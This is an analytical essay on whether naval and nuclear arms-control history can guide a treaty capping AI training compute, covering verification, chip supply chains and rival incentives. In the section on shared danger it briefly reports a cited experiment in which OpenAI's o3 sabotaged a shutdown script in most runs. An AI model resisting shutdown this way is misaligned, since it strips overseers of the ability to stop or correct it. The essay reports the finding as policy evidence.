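Unlike a warship, a trained model can be copied and used by several parties at once. Lamberth and Scharre report that developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and image model DALL·E within 14 and 15 months, respectively, and that Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the message board 4chan. Using a model generally takes far less compute than training it, so a cap on training compute does little to limit the use of copies. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI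 from nuclear history. She notes that even researchers who want to control chips much as governments control uranium concede that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

Copying makes a cap harder to keep overall, but it also reduces what a state gains by breaking one, since rivals may steal the result. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with the same level of security, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

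### Commercial chips in private hands

Computing capacity earns money, which battleships never did, so a compute cap costs companies income. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and commercial competition would each drive AI development even if the other stopped. A compute cap therefore has to restrain both governments seeking security and companies seeking profit, which makes it harder to agree on than a limit on battleships.

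Private ownership adds to the difficulty. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that governments develop and keep nuclear weapons themselves, while private industry leads in AI. AI experts are also closer to commercial interests than the scientists on government nuclear programmes were. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A treaty between governments would directly address only the race between the superpowers.

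In 1922 each government could order its own navy to stop building. A government that caps compute has to pass a law and defend it against companies with money and customers. It can then, however, license and inspect those companies, which are few. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest such companies.

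Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty would bind only one side, because American courts would hold companies to it while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies ignore it. The United States had the same worry about the Soviet Union, and it relied on satellites and inspectors rather than Soviet courts to check compliance. A compute treaty would need its own evidence from inside Chinese data centres.

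### Vaynman and Volpe's two tests

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone can't explain why states limited warships but not drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 military technologies, Vaynman and Volpe divide the problem into two parts.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether engineers develop them separately, whether their owners deploy them differently and how long it takes to convert one to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and when integration is high they learn more than the treaty requires, which makes governments reluctant to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low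 distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

| Technology | Distinguishable? | Highly integrated? | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | No | No | A deal needs intrusive inspections | The 1964 freeze proposal failed over inspections |
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | No | Few obstacles | SALT and START |
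| Warships | Yes | Yes | Monitoring from outside, or limited inspections | Naval treaties without inspectors |
| Spacecraft since 1970 | No | Yes | Dead zone | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
| AI systems | No | Yes | Dead zone | No ceiling so far |

The two rows for rockets show that a technology's military and civilian versions can become easier to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the end of the decade it was putting missiles in silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, but Vaynman and Volpe think this change in the rockets mattered independently of the satellites.

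A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so they didn't classify AI chips. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applied their framework to the development of large AI models and found compute a more promising place to draw a line than data or algorithms. But he warned that chips used for climate modelling can equally support military planning. Daley ranks large clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines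 or a weapon.

Where AI chips belong in the table depends on what the treaty forbids. A ban on military training would require inspectors to tell an army's model from a bank's. A limit on every large training run, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, avoids that question, but inspectors still have to tell training from serving customers. If the treaty limits the number of advanced chips a country owns, inspectors don't need to know what the chips are used for. The chips would then be closest to warships, because both are easy to define and recognise but are found among valuable commercial and military work. Chips would be far easier to conceal, though, and 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race* attributes much of the Washington Treaty's success to the fact that battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide".

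Vaynman and Volpe's results offer some support for choosing an easily recognised item to limit. The two researchers divide the history of 24 technologies into 29 episodes. States accepted or imposed some limit in all 18 episodes with distinguishable technologies, but in only four of the other 11. The samples are small, and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they classified the technologies.

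### Power that nobody can read from the plans

A naval architect could estimate a battleship's strength from its guns, armour and speed before the yard finished it. Belfield observes that people often learn what an AI system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. This makes a compute cap harder to set, because negotiators don't know what they would be giving up or how much danger would remain.

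Lamberth and Scharre recall that before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters. A compute treaty that names today's training methods could similarly fail to cover later ones. But Lamberth and Scharre also find that states may give up a weapon more easily before their forces rely on it. By that reasoning, a cap on models nobody has trained should be easier to accept than the withdrawal of models already in use.

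### A lead that might last

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering an attack, a few extra warheads changed little. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because a lead might become a lasting monopoly. He calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that governments can learn from it how to monitor an agreement, but it doesn't give them a reason to want one.

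In one example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the deal is worth 10 and success is worth 80, and a 67 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If success is worth more than 110, cheating is still worthwhile even when detection is certain, because the small chance of succeeding first outweighs the loss of the deal.

States can agree to a ceiling without parity, as Japan did when it accepted a smaller fleet in 1922. But the Washington settlement left Japan stronger than its rivals in its own part of the Pacific. AI has no equivalent of home waters where the second-best system would be enough, so a state could find an inferior position harder to accept.

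Hatz describes two attempts to apply nuclear history to this problem. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, whereas the treaty came after both superpowers had become vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose creating vulnerability deliberately by having each power threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. That threat would work only if a power could detect the attempt in time.

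Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. If models leak as easily as Ord expects, a lead might not last long. But a government can refuse a cap just because it worries that its rival will take the lead first, even if it isn't sure that lead would be permanent.

### Few suppliers and a shared danger

The supply of chips makes a compute cap easier to enforce than most weapons ceilings. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the equipment on the export-control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that sell nuclear technology. Each dual-use item on those lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Lamberth and Scharre add that chip controls can work even if some chips get past them, because a developer needs a large amount of compute to train a leading model.

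The same concentration can make a treaty less attractive to the country that benefits from it. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access without negotiating. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States has the most bargaining power now, but it also has the least need for a treaty.

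AI could also endanger the country that builds it. Japan feared American battleships, but neither navy feared that its own ships would escape its control. In the example from Coe and Vaynman's model, suppose success has a three-in-four chance of being worth 80 and a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster worth −200. Its expected value falls to 10 (0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 200), and cheating is no longer worthwhile, even without monitoring.

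That incentive depends on governments believing in the danger. Wasil and colleagues note that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risk of unintentionally misaligned AI at a British summit in 2023. But Hatz finds that researchers often contrast the disagreement over AI risks with the more unified reaction to Hiroshima. Even people who accept evidence of danger can oppose slowing down. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They still recommend going "as quickly as possible" because they fear China's AI more.

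### Rejecting the analogy or narrowing it

*AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary from the R Street Institute, says that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain" and argues that nobody can count a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) in a way that tracks capability. But training compute is a better candidate, and tonnage was itself a poor guide to fighting power. The stronger objection to the comparison is that better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can produce. The commentary also claims that the Washington Treaty favoured Japan, which withdrew after other countries had planned around its limits, though much of the American naval shortfall arose because Congress built less than the treaty allowed.

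Dodge and Hochberg go further and say that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The claim is persuasive for talent and weights, but it is harder to reconcile with their demand for strict controls on chips, including those already sold, because enforcing those controls also requires finding out who has the chips.

Defenders of the analogy usually claim less than its critics suppose. Hatz argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, show which mistakes to avoid and make ambitious proposals thinkable, even where it offers no institution to copy. Baker uses the analogy only to judge how hard verification would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies on the analogy more heavily, partly because nuclear treaties provide the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable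 agreements. It also cites AI researchers' familiarity with the basic ideas of deterrence, which makes a proposal easier to explain but is not evidence that the proposal would work.

### The treaties that nobody signed

Wasil and colleagues drew their lessons from five international security arrangements that states had concluded, and the naval treaties, SALT, START and the CFE Treaty are also successful negotiations. Studying successes can show how negotiators counted ships or inspected missiles, but not how often rivals in a similar position fail to agree. Lamberth and Scharre call arms control the exception rather than the rule, and find that it succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Costlow attributes the 1922 agreement to "a confluence of factors".

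It can also make a common feature look like a cause of success. Battleships and cruisers were both easy to see, but the three leading naval powers, which had agreed to limit battleships in 1922, failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and succeeded only in 1930. The treaties are also not independent cases, because the United States helped negotiate all of them and New START's negotiators borrowed definitions and procedures from START I.

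Vaynman and Volpe reduce the problem by including technologies that states tried and failed to limit, as well as some they never tried to limit. They left out components such as microprocessors because they thought states had little to gain from limiting them in the first place. Including them would have added many cases without an agreement and seemed to strengthen their theory. The lack of any earlier limit on microprocessors is therefore weak evidence that governments couldn't agree to limit AI chips if they came to see a reason to.
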